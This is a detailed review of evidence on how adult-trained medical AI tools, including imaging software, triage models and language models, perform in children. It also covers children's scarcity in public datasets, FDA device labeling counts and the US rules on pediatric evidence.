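The model recognized 78% of the most urgent children, compared with 86% of the most urgent patients of all ages. In the next category down, it recognized 40% of children and 53% of all patients. But when it placed a child in the most urgent category, it was right 30% of the time, compared with 21% for all patients. F1, a common score that combines these two measures, was therefore higher for children (0.44) than for all patients (0.34). F1 alone would suggest that the model worked better in children, although it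 missed a larger share of the most urgent cases among them.

These differences may not be reliable. Roller and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the urgency labels in the hospital's data were wrong, and they note that staff tend to rate children as more urgent than they are, so a model can lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label. They also did not test whether the age differences in this task could be due to chance.

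*Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout* (2026) describes a more direct test of adult training. The researchers trained emergency triage models on vital signs and clinical text from adults only, then ran them on children. Performance fell significantly, which agrees with the imaging studies. A change to the training recovered part of the loss without using any children's data.

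Some developers avoid the problem by leaving children out. The medical records company Epic trained its Curiosity model on the records of 118 million patients to predict future medical events, but excluded children because their care differs too much from adults'. *TEDDY* (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from the records of 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital. The model predicts new diagnoses with a median AUC of 0.72 across 797 conditions, and its results were similar in five age bands from infancy to late adolescence.

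TEDDY's results include no adults, and comparing its AUC with an adult model's would be misleading. Neeley and colleagues compared each child who developed a condition with children of the same sex and similar age who did not. Without such matching, a model can achieve a high AUC from age alone. If a test of heart disease prediction includes both toddlers and 80-year-olds, a model that uses only age will rank most pairs correctly, but its AUC among ten-year-olds could still be close to 0.5. An overall AUC for all ages can therefore be higher than the AUC in every age group.

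### Language models

Language models raise a different problem, because a test of pediatric questions may simply be harder than a test of adult ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, whatever the patient's age. If 80% of the adult questions are easy but only 40% of the pediatric ones, it will score

- 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% on the adult questions
- 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72% on the pediatric questions

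The model appears to be 12 points worse at pediatrics, but the patients' age does not cause the gap. To measure the effect of age, researchers would have to match pediatric and adult questions for difficulty, or present the same case twice and change only the patient's age and the facts that depend on it, such as weight and normal heart rate.

*Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (Zhu, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on exam questions and cases covering 211 childhood diseases. The best model correctly answered more than 90% of single-answer questions set at the level of a junior hospital doctor and 88.75% of those set at the level of a senior one. The highest average score was 0.58 out of 1 on two-stage cases, where new test results arrived in the second stage. The models did worse on harder tasks, but the study included no adult questions, so it cannot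 show whether they do worse with children than with adults. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models tell patients how urgently they need care, splits its results by age. Accuracy was 44% for infants, 43% for children and 55% for adolescents, compared with 59% when patients of any age described their own symptoms. But the three age groups contained only 9, 11 and 11 test items. A score of 6 out of 11 has a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 79%, so *CARE-Bench* rightly calls the comparisons descriptive. Missing information had a much clearer effect. Accuracy was 67% when the model had been told enough to judge and 34% when it had not.

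One study found a gap in the opposite direction. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, asked three language models to summarize medical studies of children, adults and older adults, and checked whether the summaries kept the details about age. The models kept these details least faithfully for studies of adults. Perhaps writers and models both tend to leave age unstated when the patients are adults, because adults are the default. The models were also more likely to invent details about groups that appear less often in the data. A pediatrician reading a summary that omits "in adults" might assume the result applies to children.

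Some newer models, such as Google's MedGemma, read images as well as text. MedGemma answered 84% of questions correctly on a chest x-ray test, compared with 77% for the best of three trainee radiologists. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) tried it on children's x-rays from ordinary practice in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. MedGemma reported a normal heart in an infant whose heart looked greatly enlarged because of fluid around it. It also failed to suggest tuberculosis in a child who had it, but it made the same mistake with an adult. These are single cases chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for either group. The adult case is a reason not to blame every failure in a child on the child's age.

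### Authorized products and harm to patients

Half of the 20 imaging studies in the Laborie review tested commercial products. The seven products include the Siemens nodule detector, both spinal fracture programs, Lunit INSIGHT and AI-Thyroid, so the poor results do not come only from research prototypes. FlyerScan, MONAI and the pneumonia models are research or open-source tools, and the coeliac model still needs testing in routine practice before hospitals adopt it.

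A product can fail in children and still work for its authorized use. Lunit INSIGHT was meant for adults when Shin and colleagues tested it in children, so they measured how it would perform if a hospital used it off-label. That is useful if hospitals do use it this way, but the study did not measure how often they do.

None of the 20 studies measured harm to patients. All of them ran the software on old images whose diagnoses were already known, so no child's treatment depended on the output. In practice, a nodule the software misses goes undetected only if the radiologist misses it too. The error rates could therefore overstate the harm if radiologists catch most of the errors, or understate it if they trust the software too much.

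In 2022, the American College of Radiology publicly warned that triage software trained on adults could move children with important findings down the queue and delay their care. Laborie and colleagues looked for studies of such software in children and found none.

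## Why do the gaps arise, and what narrows them?

An adult-trained model can fail in a child for four main reasons. The child's anatomy is different, the scan may look different, the disease may be rarer or more common than in adults, and the developers may have chosen the labels or the operating point with adults in mind. The cause determines the remedy, and some remedies are much easier than others. Moving an operating point means changing one number, while retraining requires children's scans, experts to label them, and access to the model's internals. Hospitals rarely have that access for commercial products.

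### A larger heart in a smaller chest

The best experiment on anatomy comes from Lauren Erdman's group at Cincinnati Children's Hospital and concerns cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. Doctors judge heart size on a chest x-ray by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and they usually call an adult's heart enlarged if the ratio is above 0.5. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests, so doctors allow them a higher ratio. For example, a healthy infant with a heart 5.5 cm wide and a chest 10 cm wide has a ratio of 0.55, which would be too high for an adult. Enlarging the x-ray to adult size would not help, because both widths would grow in proportion and the ratio would stay the same.

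*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes four models that researchers trained to recognize cardiomegaly, each on a different public collection of mostly adult x-rays. Two collections were American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese. The researchers set each model's operating point to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity on similar x-rays. They then ran the models on x-rays of healthy adults and of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a pediatric hospital in Vietnam. Because everyone tested was healthy, every positive result was a false alarm.

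Among children, the false alarm rate rose as age fell, whichever dataset the model was trained on, but it had no consistent relationship with age among adults. The preprint reports a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false alarm rate, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. This measures how regular the trend was, not how many children the models got wrong. A Microsoft Research summary, also titled *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, puts the error rate as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1. The final paper, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026, also found the most false alarms in children under two, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026).

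All the children came from the same hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain why the models did worse in infants than in ten-year-olds. Most studies that compare children with adults cannot rule this out. Children's x-rays also often have lower contrast because hospitals use less radiation, so the researchers adjusted the images to remove the difference. The false alarms remained, including in the published version of the study, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets*.

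However, the images differ in more than contrast. For example, young children are more likely to move during an x-ray. Because all the children were healthy, the experiment also cannot show how many enlarged hearts the models would miss.

The lung-outlining software that failed in infants provides separate evidence that anatomy matters. It warps sample outlines until they fit the new patient, and Candemir and colleagues adapted it to the lung shapes of children at different ages. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports that the Dice score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 in children under two, from 0.83 to 0.93 in those aged 2 to 10, and hardly at all in teenagers, whose lungs are already shaped like an adult's. Poor image quality could not have caused most of the original failure, because the adapted software did well on the same kind of x-rays.

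### Smaller targets and different scans

The small size of children's nodules probably explains much of the nodule detectors' poor performance. Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) note that organ-outlining models trained on adults also have particular difficulty with structures that are small or change quickly as a child grows.

Children also have less fat between their abdominal organs, according to an AuntMinnie article on software that outlines the pancreas. Fat looks darker than the organs on a CT scan, so having less of it makes the borders between organs harder to find. When outlining children's organs, LimbusAI, a commercial radiotherapy tool, often left out the lower end of the esophagus and part of the kidneys.

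There is less evidence that the scanner or its settings cause the gaps. In *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, Kumar, McIntosh and colleagues used children's scans from two CT scanners with different settings and image reconstruction software. A model trained on scans from one did equally well on scans from the other. The nodule detectors had mixed results on the effect of radiation dose. Dose may matter for small, faint targets, but it is unlikely to explain why a model fails to outline an infant's spleen.

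### Good ranking, wrong operating point

Lunit INSIGHT, the South Korean chest x-ray software, scores each possible finding from 0 to 100 and reports those above 15. This cutoff, or operating point, is the same for every patient and every finding. In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, Shin, Han and colleagues examined whether 15 was right for patients under 19 at one hospital. They looked for the best operating points on 4,727 x-rays from March to August 2021, then tested them on 2,630 x-rays from the next three months.

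The adult operating point worked worst for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in children aged two and under, for whom the best operating point was 3.

| X-rays, ages 2 and under | Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to August | 15 | 50% | 99.8% |
| March to August | 3 | 100% | 94.3% |
| September to November | 15 | 40% | 99.7% |
| September to November | 3 | 60% | 96.9% |

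The researchers chose the new operating point to suit the x-rays from the first period, so the perfect sensitivity there is unsurprising. The gain was much smaller on the later x-rays, which are a fairer test. The Laborie review describes an improvement from 50% to 60%, but that combines the starting figure from the first period with the final figure from the second.

All these percentages come from very few cases. The published figures imply eight x-rays with a pneumothorax in the first period and five in the second, so the software went from finding two of those five to finding three. The new operating point also raised false alarms on the later x-rays from about 3 to 31 per 1,000 without a pneumothorax.

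The AUC for these young children was 0.978 in the first period, which seems hard to reconcile with missing half the cases. The specificities in the table explain it. Imagine 1,000 young children without a pneumothorax, of whom 998 score below 15 and 943 score below 3. The four cases that the software caught scored above 15, so each outscored at least 998 of the 1,000. The four it missed scored between 3 and 15, so each still outscored at least 943. The AUC is the average share of healthy children that a sick child outscores, so it must be at least

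(0.998 + 0.943) / 2 = 0.97.

The software had ranked the sick children very well, but half of them scored below a limit that suited adults.

Changing the decision threshold can help catch only the cases that the model already ranks high. In the later period, two of the five cases scored below 3, and catching them would have caused many more false alarms.

No single adjustment suits all findings. For children aged two and under, the best operating point was 15 for nodules, the same as for adults, and 16 for consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung. For fluid around the lungs, it was 8, but switching to 8 found no additional cases on the later x-rays and lowered specificity from 99.5% to 96.2%.

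Part of the gap may come from how hospitals x-ray young children. Patients who cannot stand usually have the x-ray taken from front to back, often with a portable machine at the bedside. Across all ages in the first period, the AI at its adult operating point caught 80% of pneumothoraxes on portable x-rays and 96.5% on other x-rays. Shin and colleagues cite a study of adults in which 88.2% of AI pneumothorax alarms were correct on standard views but only 20.1% on front-to-back views. Infants and bedridden adults may therefore get unreliable results for the same reason.

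### How common the disease is

How common a disease is affects how often an alarm is correct, but it does not in itself change a tool's sensitivity or specificity. It therefore cannot explain the false alarms in Erdman's experiment, in which all the children were healthy, or the poor outlines of infants' lungs.

For example, the software flagged all 132 of the Korean x-rays that showed a nodule in the first period, and its specificity was 97%. But only 2.8% of the x-rays showed a nodule, so its 133 false alarms made up half of all its nodule alarms. If 20% of the x-rays had shown nodules, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced 200 correct alarms and 24 false ones per 1,000 x-rays. Doctors would then have had far more reason to trust the software, because 89% of its alarms would have been correct.

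The AUC does not depend on disease frequency either, which fits AI-Thyroid's steady results at two hospitals with very different rates of cancer. But a model trained on patients with a 20% rate of disease will tend to overestimate the probability of disease in a group with a 2% rate, even if it ranks everyone correctly.

Differences in age can also make two datasets look more different than they are. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared how often findings appear in two large American collections of chest x-rays, both of which Erdman's group used for training. Adjusting for patients' age and sex removed about 25% to 40% of the difference. The rest must have other causes, such as the kind of patients each hospital treats or how each team labeled its images.

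### Retraining on children's scans

If anatomy causes much of the gap, training on children's scans should close much of it, and it usually does. *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024), the full paper from the Kumar group, compared models trained on adults only, children only, or both. Each model learned an organ from 290 to 300 scans, so differences in the results reflect the patients' age group rather than the number of scans.

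In children aged two and under, the adult-trained models had average Dice scores below 0.5 for the bladder and spleen. With children's scans in the training data, the average was above 0.85 for every organ in every age group. The Laborie review gives different figures for the same paper, with adult-trained scores of 0.07 to 0.65 across organs in the youngest group and scores of at least 0.78 after training on children. The paper's abstract reports that adult-trained models still performed well on large organs such as the liver and kidneys. In all these accounts, though, the adult-trained models failed on some organs in the youngest children, and training on pediatric scans largely fixed the problem.

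Chatterjee and colleagues reached a similar result with TotalSegmentator, a widely used CT tool. They compared a new model trained only on children's scans with an adult model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on children's scans. The two worked about equally well. Dice scores rose by 47% to 66% for the adrenal glands and by 79% for the duodenum, two of the organs on which the original tool had done worst. The two studies shared many of the children's scans, so their results are not fully independent.

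Retraining can work with few patients. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* reports on models for a liver tumor that mostly affects very young children. A model trained on CT scans of 56 children scored 0.86 on 48 others, while an adult-trained model scored 0.55. The pediatric model had an advantage because its training and test scans came from the same clinical trial, so it might do less well elsewhere.

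A more advanced model does not make up for a lack of children's data. Lhermitte and colleagues trained three types of model to outline stroke damage on adults' brain scans and tested them on 20 children aged 1 to 4. The best type scored 0.79 in adults and 0.57 in children, while the weakest scored 0.54 and 0.40. In children, the best type did better than the weakest, but only about as well as the weakest did in adults.

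Older children may gain little from retraining. A lung-outlining model that Rajaraman and colleagues trained only on children scored 0.93 in those under two, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 when the training data included adult x-rays. For children two and older, training on adults worked just as well. The test groups contained only 11 to 17 x-rays each, but Candemir and colleagues found the same pattern by age.

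Retraining a model for children could make it worse for adults. Bermudez and colleagues looked for this effect in SLANT, the brain-outlining tool, using scans of 30 children aged 2 to 4.

| Version of SLANT | Dice score in children | Dice score in adults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.715 |
| Retrained on children only | 0.90 | 0.698 |
| Retrained on children and adults | 0.89 | 0.704 |

Scores for adults fell by less than 0.02 in either case, and mixing in adult scans made the drop slightly smaller. Kumar and colleagues found that the model trained on both children and adults did as well in adults as the adult-only model, and concluded that hospitals do not need separate models for children. Developers therefore have little reason to fear that including children will make their product worse for adults, at least for outlining organs.

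### When balanced data is not enough

Research on breast cancer scans shows that including enough patients of every age does not always close the gaps. The patients in that research were all women and nearly all adults, so the results are a warning about method and do not measure any gap in children.

*Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examined MAMA-MIA, a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 cancer patients. Automated outlines of the tumors were less accurate in younger women. To test whether this was because the collection included fewer of them, the researchers trained a new model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older women, 349 of each. The new model still scored lower in women up to about 40 (0.730) than in those over 55 (0.770).

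In a second paper, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, the same researchers looked for the cause. They first gave each age group the same number of patients and the same mix of easy and hard cases, then examined the labels. MAMA-MIA has two outlines of every tumor, one by an expert radiologist and one by a machine, and the machine's outlines are worse for younger women.

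| Training data, equal numbers by age | Outlines used for testing | Gap in Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines | Expert | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines, equal difficulty | Expert | 0.036 |
| Expert outlines | Machine | 0.056 |
| Machine outlines | Expert | 0.066 |

Balancing the difficulty made almost no difference. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger women's tumors are harder for a model to learn in ways that the number of cases does not reflect. These tumors were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. Their larger size alone should have raised the younger women's Dice scores.

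Using the machine's flawed outlines as test labels made the gap look 40% larger than it really was. Training a new model on those outlines widened the real gap by 66%, because the new model learned the old one's mistakes. But none of these gaps is large. In the original automated outlines, age accounted for only about 1% of the variation in Dice scores.

The danger from labels could be greater in pediatrics, where few experts are available to draw outlines. A developer might save time by using an adult-trained model to outline children's organs and then training a new one on those outlines. If the adult model cuts off part of the kidneys, the new model will learn to do the same, and a test against similar outlines would count the mistake as correct. Bermudez and colleagues also began with automated outlines of children's brains, but had an expert correct them by hand.

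### Which gaps developers could predict

Developers could have predicted some of these failures without running any model on children. Doctors already knew that young children's hearts are large relative to their chests, so a cardiomegaly detector trained on adults was likely to raise false alarms in infants. The minimum nodule size in the Siemens detector's specifications was a similar warning. Anyone who knows a tool's sensitivity and specificity in children, and how rare the disease is, can calculate how many of the tool's alarms will be false.

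The size of a gap is much harder to predict. A developer who knew that infants' lungs have a different shape still could not have predicted whether the Dice score would be 0.8 or 0.37. Operating points are even harder to predict. In the same young children and with the same software, the best operating point was far below the adult one for pneumothorax and slightly above it for consolidation. Developers could find these values only by testing the software on children, not by reasoning from anatomy. The disappointing results on the later x-rays show that developers also need a second test, on new patients, to find out whether the correction works.

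Doctors' knowledge of growth is still useful for planning such tests. Since outlining tools failed worst below age two, a developer who can test only 200 children would learn more from 100 infants and toddlers than from a mostly adolescent sample.

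## How often do children appear in the data and labeling of medical AI?

Children are rare in the public collections of scans that developers can use to train or test models. A review of these collections, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026, found that children made up 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or 1.2%. Children are also uncommon in the labeling of authorized AI devices, though the share depends on the definition. Two studies of largely the same FDA list arrived at 17% and 4.4%.

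### Public collections of scans

The *Nature Health* researchers examined 203 public datasets. Only 135 had usable information on patients' ages, and just five were exclusively pediatric, AuntMinnie reports. The remaining third gave no ages. Cincinnati Children's describes this in its summary as a third of images, but the first author's poster, Hua, Heller and colleagues' *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, confirms that the figure refers to datasets. The share of images without ages could be very different, because some datasets are far larger than others.

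Children are about 22% of the US population but need fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging examinations is a fairer benchmark for the public datasets. That share was about 4% across seven US healthcare systems in 2016, according to the review's preprint, Erdman, Heller and colleagues' *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age* (2025). If children made up 4% of the patients in the public datasets, there would be about 20,500 of them, more than three times the actual number.

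The shortage is much worse for some types of scan than for others. The ratios below are from the published review. The percentages in the last column are from the preprint, which covered 180 datasets, so they may have changed since.

| Type of scan | Adult images per child's image | Children's share of images | Largest source of children's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | 14% | Heart scans (100%) |
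| X-ray | 128 | 0.8% | Hand x-rays for judging bone age (70%) |
| MRI | 298 | 0.3% | Brain scans of newborns deprived of oxygen (77%) |
| CT | 317 | 0.3% | A collection for research on low-dose CT (72%) |

Every child's ultrasound image came from a single collection of heart scans, so the apparently good supply does not help a developer whose software examines kidneys. Most of the children's x-rays show hands, so they cannot be used to train a model to read x-rays of infants' lungs. Two of the large chest x-ray collections that Erdman and colleagues used include some children, but most are older and almost none are infants. Infants are therefore the hardest age group to find in the data, even though adult-trained imaging tools fail on them most often.

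*Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent figure for CT in practice, estimating that 2.57 million children had a CT scan in the United States in 2023, or 4.2% of all CT patients. Its counts of examinations, which the medical blog Guts and Growth (2025) reproduces, give a ratio of about 29 adult examinations to every child examination. The ratio in the public data is 317 to 1, about eleven times as high. The comparison is rough because the review counted images, and one CT examination can produce hundreds.

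Hospitals have plenty of children's scans. The number of US children who had a CT in 2023 alone is more than 400 times the number of children in all 135 datasets. Some research groups have built large private collections. Zapotoczny and colleagues mention NeoCLIP, a project that gathered more than 20,000 chest x-rays of newborns over 16 years.

The review counted only data that anyone can download without the owner's approval. This excluded most childhood cancer collections in a major archive, because their owners control access more strictly. Children could therefore make up more than 1.2% of all the data available to researchers, including data that requires approval. Erdman and colleagues also checked whether cancer collections, which contain many older patients, explained the shortage of children. Leaving these collections out barely changed the result.

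### From public data to products

Academic research relies heavily on public data. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 46 papers from a specialist medical imaging conference in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 37 used public datasets, 39 did not report patients' ages, and only one was about children. MedSAM, a general-purpose model for outlining structures in medical images, drew on 26 public datasets with an estimated 14 children among 8,508 patients.

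Sixteen of the datasets in the preprint reused images from earlier datasets, and eight of those left out ages that the originals had included. Keeping an existing age column takes almost no work, unlike collecting new scans of infants, which takes years.

It is less clear how much public data influence the devices that hospitals buy. Companies can also train on data from partner hospitals, and Zapotoczny and colleagues could not consistently determine from public documents what data a device's maker had used. Scarce public data on children could plausibly lead to few pediatric devices, but the review did not test this.

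Medical language models may have a similar problem. *What About the Children?* describes pediatrics as underrepresented in the question sets researchers use to test them.

### Two counts of devices for children

Brewster and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for 876 AI devices authorized by March 2024. The labeling for 149 of them (17%) explicitly included patients under 18. Another 292 were for adults only, and the documents for the other 435 did not mention pediatric use.

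Zapotoczny and colleagues used the November 2024 version of the list, which had 952 entries. A language model extracted each device's "indications for use", the statement of what the device does and for whom, and people checked the output. Only 42 devices (4.4%) had specific ages under 18 in this statement, such as "2 years and older". Another 102 were for patients of "all ages", or for adults and children in general. For 565 devices, the statement did not include an age.

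The 17% and 4.4% figures are compatible because Brewster and colleagues counted any explicit mention of children, while the 4.4% leaves out general phrases such as "all ages". Adding the 42 and the 102 gives 144 devices, or 15%.

| Labeling | Brewster and colleagues | Zapotoczny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Includes children | 149 (17%) | 144 (15%) |
| – with specific ages | Not counted separately | 42 (4.4%) |
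| – "all ages" or similar | Not counted separately | 102 (10.7%) |
| Adults only | 292 (33%) | 237 (25%) |
| No age given | 435 (50%) | 565 (59%) |
| Fetal use, or no statement available | – | 6 (0.6%) |
| Total | 876 | 952 |

The later study counted more devices overall but fewer for children, so the growth of the list cannot explain the remaining difference. A more likely reason is that Zapotoczny and colleagues took ages only from the indications statement, while Brewster and colleagues used more of the approval documents. This would also explain why the later study found so many more devices with no stated age.

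The 15% or 17% is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know whether a device's labeling covers children at all. The 4.4% is more relevant to a doctor with a six-month-old patient, but it is still too high because many of those 42 devices are only for older children.

The answer changes again under FDA's definition of pediatric patients as those under 22. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices that specified ages under 22, but 74 of these were only for people aged 18 and over. Of the 116, 15 (13%) followed the age bands that FDA recommends. Age labeling is no more precise for other kinds of devices. In their earlier study of 101 high-risk devices, 8% followed the bands.

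The 42 devices for specific pediatric ages are also concentrated in a few specialties, with 18 in radiology and 13 in neurology. Ten of the 18 specialties on the list, including ophthalmology and dentistry, have none. Most of these devices are for adults too. Only five distinct devices were exclusively for children, and the first reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device.

Both counts are out of date. The FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), and its list reached 1,614 in September 2026. About four in ten of the devices now listed were in neither study, and children's share among them could be different.

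An older count suggests that the share had not changed much before then. In 2023, an American College of Radiology working group found that 3% of more than 200 imaging products in the college's catalog were described as intended for children. Zapotoczny and colleagues counted 18 of 723 radiology devices, or 2.5%, with specific pediatric ages.

### Unreported does not mean untested

A label that includes children does not show whether the device was tested on them, so Brewster and colleagues also looked at how makers described their validation data. Of the 149 devices for children, 28 had a description that included pediatric patients, and 22 had been validated on adults only. For the other 99, it was unclear from the documents whether the validation data included children. Most of these documents gave no ages, and a few gave only the average and spread of ages.

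News coverage often turned this into a claim that makers had tested only one in five of the devices on children. The Becker's Hospital Review headline, *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train*, is wrong in two ways. It counts the 99 unclear cases as devices that used no children's data, and it confuses validation with training, which the study did not examine. *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children*, from the researchers' own institution, Boston Children's Hospital, correctly notes that the 19% "explicitly reported" using pediatric data, but it also refers to the devices' development rather than their validation.

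The share of devices with pediatric validation data could be anywhere from 19% (28 of 149), if none of the 99 devices without a clear answer had such data, to 85% (127 of 149), if all of them did. Among the 50 devices with a clear answer, 28 (56%) had included children. The share among the other 99 is probably lower, because makers with good pediatric data have more reason to publish it.

FDA may have seen evidence that the public has not. Nelson, Zeng and colleagues (2023), a group of FDA staff and radiologists, explain in *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients* that the public summary of a 510(k) is brief and that the user manual or the manufacturer may provide more information. They also write that performance data must support the uses in a device's indications. This makes the 22 devices validated only in adults the most troubling part of the study by Brewster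 and colleagues. Either the summaries left out tests on children, or FDA accepted other evidence as sufficient, such as adult results.

Even a device tested on children may not suit a particular child. Nelson and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to use chest x-ray software on infants. The software's indications cover "adult and pediatric patients", but neither the public summary nor the manual gives an age range, so the doctor contacts the maker and learns that the youngest patient in the tests was 12. Brewster and colleagues would have counted such a device among the 28 if its public summary had mentioned those 12-year-olds.

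Makers often leave out the ages of validation patients, whether or not a device is for children. They reported ages for 36% of the devices for children and 26% of the rest. Twelve of the other devices had children in their validation data, although their labeling did not cover children. Public evidence is also limited for adults. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

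The share of devices known to be both labeled for children and tested on them has stayed at 3.2%. Lu, Hua and Erdman, in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age*, cite a 2023 count of 22 out of 692 devices, and Brewster and colleagues found 28 out of 876.

### Does FDA take longer over devices for children?

If including children slowed a device's review, companies would have a reason to leave them out of the labeling. Zapotoczny and colleagues report a median review of 162 days for the 42 devices with specific pediatric ages, four weeks longer than the 134 days for 906 others. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time (P = .049). The result is barely below the conventional .05 threshold for statistical significance.

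Other figures in the same study weaken the result further. Reviews of devices with specific adult ages, a group that includes 35 of the 42 pediatric devices, took a median of 158 days, almost as long as reviews of the pediatric devices. Reviews of devices for "all ages", which are also for children, took a median of only 107 days. Devices with specific ages may be more complicated, whatever the ages are. The comparison also did not adjust for the unusually large share of pediatric devices from neurology, where reviews of all devices took a median of 149 days, compared with 127 in radiology.

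The evidence is slightly better that devices for specific pediatric ages are tested more. Makers listed a registered clinical trial for six of these 42 devices, compared with 20 of the 906 others and none of the 102 for all ages. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that FDA reviewers may expect more data when a device is specifically for children. But six is a small number, and makers do not always list their trials.

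### Tools built for children

Some developers do start with children. Visiana's BoneXpert software estimates bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. Doctors use bone age to investigate growth and puberty disorders, and usually estimate it by comparing an x-ray of the hand with reference images. Visiana announced in September 2026 that the FDA had cleared the software for patients aged 2 to 21.

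The supporting study used 1,285 images from five US sites, according to Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026). Four pediatric radiologists read each image independently. The researchers used the average of three readings as the reference for assessing both BoneXpert and the fourth radiologist.

| | BoneXpert | Fourth radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.55 years | 0.76 years |
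| Images off by 1.5 years or more | 1.7% | 6.4% |

On these figures, BoneXpert made a large error on about 22 images and the radiologist on about 82. The software also gives no result when an image falls outside the range it can handle. A chest x-ray tool with a similar check could give no result for an infant's x-ray instead of an unreliable one.

By 2026, BoneXpert already had European approval, and a Scottish health board had been using it since January 2022, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *BoneXpert*. The FDA had cleared another bone-age tool, from South Korea, for children and adolescents in December 2025, as Chu (2025) reports in *Crescom wins FDA clearance for bone analysis*.

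Bone age is unusual, though, because the measurement is useful only while a person is growing. A company selling a bone-age tool has to build it for young people and test it on them. A maker of fracture software can earn most of its money from adults and add children later or not at all.

FDA cleared Rayvolve, AZmed's fracture detector, for children two years after clearing it for adults, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears AZmed's Rayvolve for pediatric x-rays*. AZmed supported its application with a study of 3,000 children's x-rays, in which Rayvolve had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 86%. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only seven of the 372 companies with devices on FDA's list in 2024 had gone back to FDA to add children to the labeling of an existing device.

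## What do device and AI rules now require about age?

No US or EU law requires a company to test a medical AI tool on children if the company intends the tool only for adults. Most binding rules on evidence apply to the patients the company chooses to cover in the labeling. EU law requires more evidence about those patients than US law does. FDA's most specific advice on results by age is in guidance, which companies do not have to follow.

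### Section 515A and the number of sick children

The main US provision on children in device applications is section 515A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which dates from 2007. Applicants must describe any groups of children who have the disease that the device treats, diagnoses or cures, and state how many children have it. This requirement applies only if the information is "readily available", according to FDA's annual report to Congress, *Premarket Approval of Pediatric Uses of Devices*.

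A company with an AI test for a heart rhythm disorder might therefore report that 4,000 American children have the disorder. It would not have to try the test on any of them, whereas PREA can require a drug company to run pediatric studies.

Section 515A covers applications for premarket approval and for humanitarian device exemptions, a route for devices that treat or diagnose rare diseases. It does not cover the 510(k) or de novo routes, so it excludes nearly all medical AI. About 97% of the entries that Zapotoczny and colleagues counted came through 510(k). Only four had premarket approval, and one of those approvals dates from 1995, before section 515A existed, so the section could have applied to at most three AI devices.

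The latest report covers the year to September 2024, in which FDA approved 56 devices through the two routes. Of these, 19 (34%) were for pediatric patients. The other 37 were only for adults, and FDA found that all of them addressed a disease or condition that pediatric patients also have.

The 19 include some devices that no child would use, because FDA counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday. Two were genetic tests of tumors, used to guide treatment of lung cancer and breast cancer, and FDA lists their youngest patients as "18 years and older". So at most 17 of the 56 approvals, or 30%, were for anyone under 18. The same definition makes the figure of 37 less striking, since a disease counts as pediatric if it affects 20-year-olds.

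Evidence from adults can support approval of a device for children, as it can for a drug. FDA relied on data from adults for 7 of the 17 pediatric devices with premarket approval, and on data from a different pediatric age group for one more. Its 2016 guidance on this kind of extrapolation covers premarket approval, humanitarian exemptions and de novo requests.

FDA also identified nine older devices that doctors use in children, who could benefit if the devices had pediatric labeling. Section 515A requires the agency to tell Congress about these devices but does not require their makers to do anything.

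Between 2008 and 2024, 255 of 869 device approvals (29%) were for pediatric patients. The share was 18% in 2019 and 53% in 2023, but the agency describes the overall change as limited. Reporting how many children have a disease has not clearly led companies to make more devices for them, although nobody knows what the share would have been without the reporting law.

### What binds a maker that uses 510(k)

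FDA's regulations require the public summary of a 510(k) to describe the intended patients only "where appropriate", which helps explain how more than half of AI devices could reach the market with no age in their indications.

FDA reviewers also largely decide what evidence about children a device needs. Zapotoczny and colleagues explain that the law sets no separate standard of evidence for pediatric devices. Reviewers weigh benefits and risks case by case, and they must ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer the question. A reviewer who worries about infants can ask for data on them, but another might accept a similar device without any.

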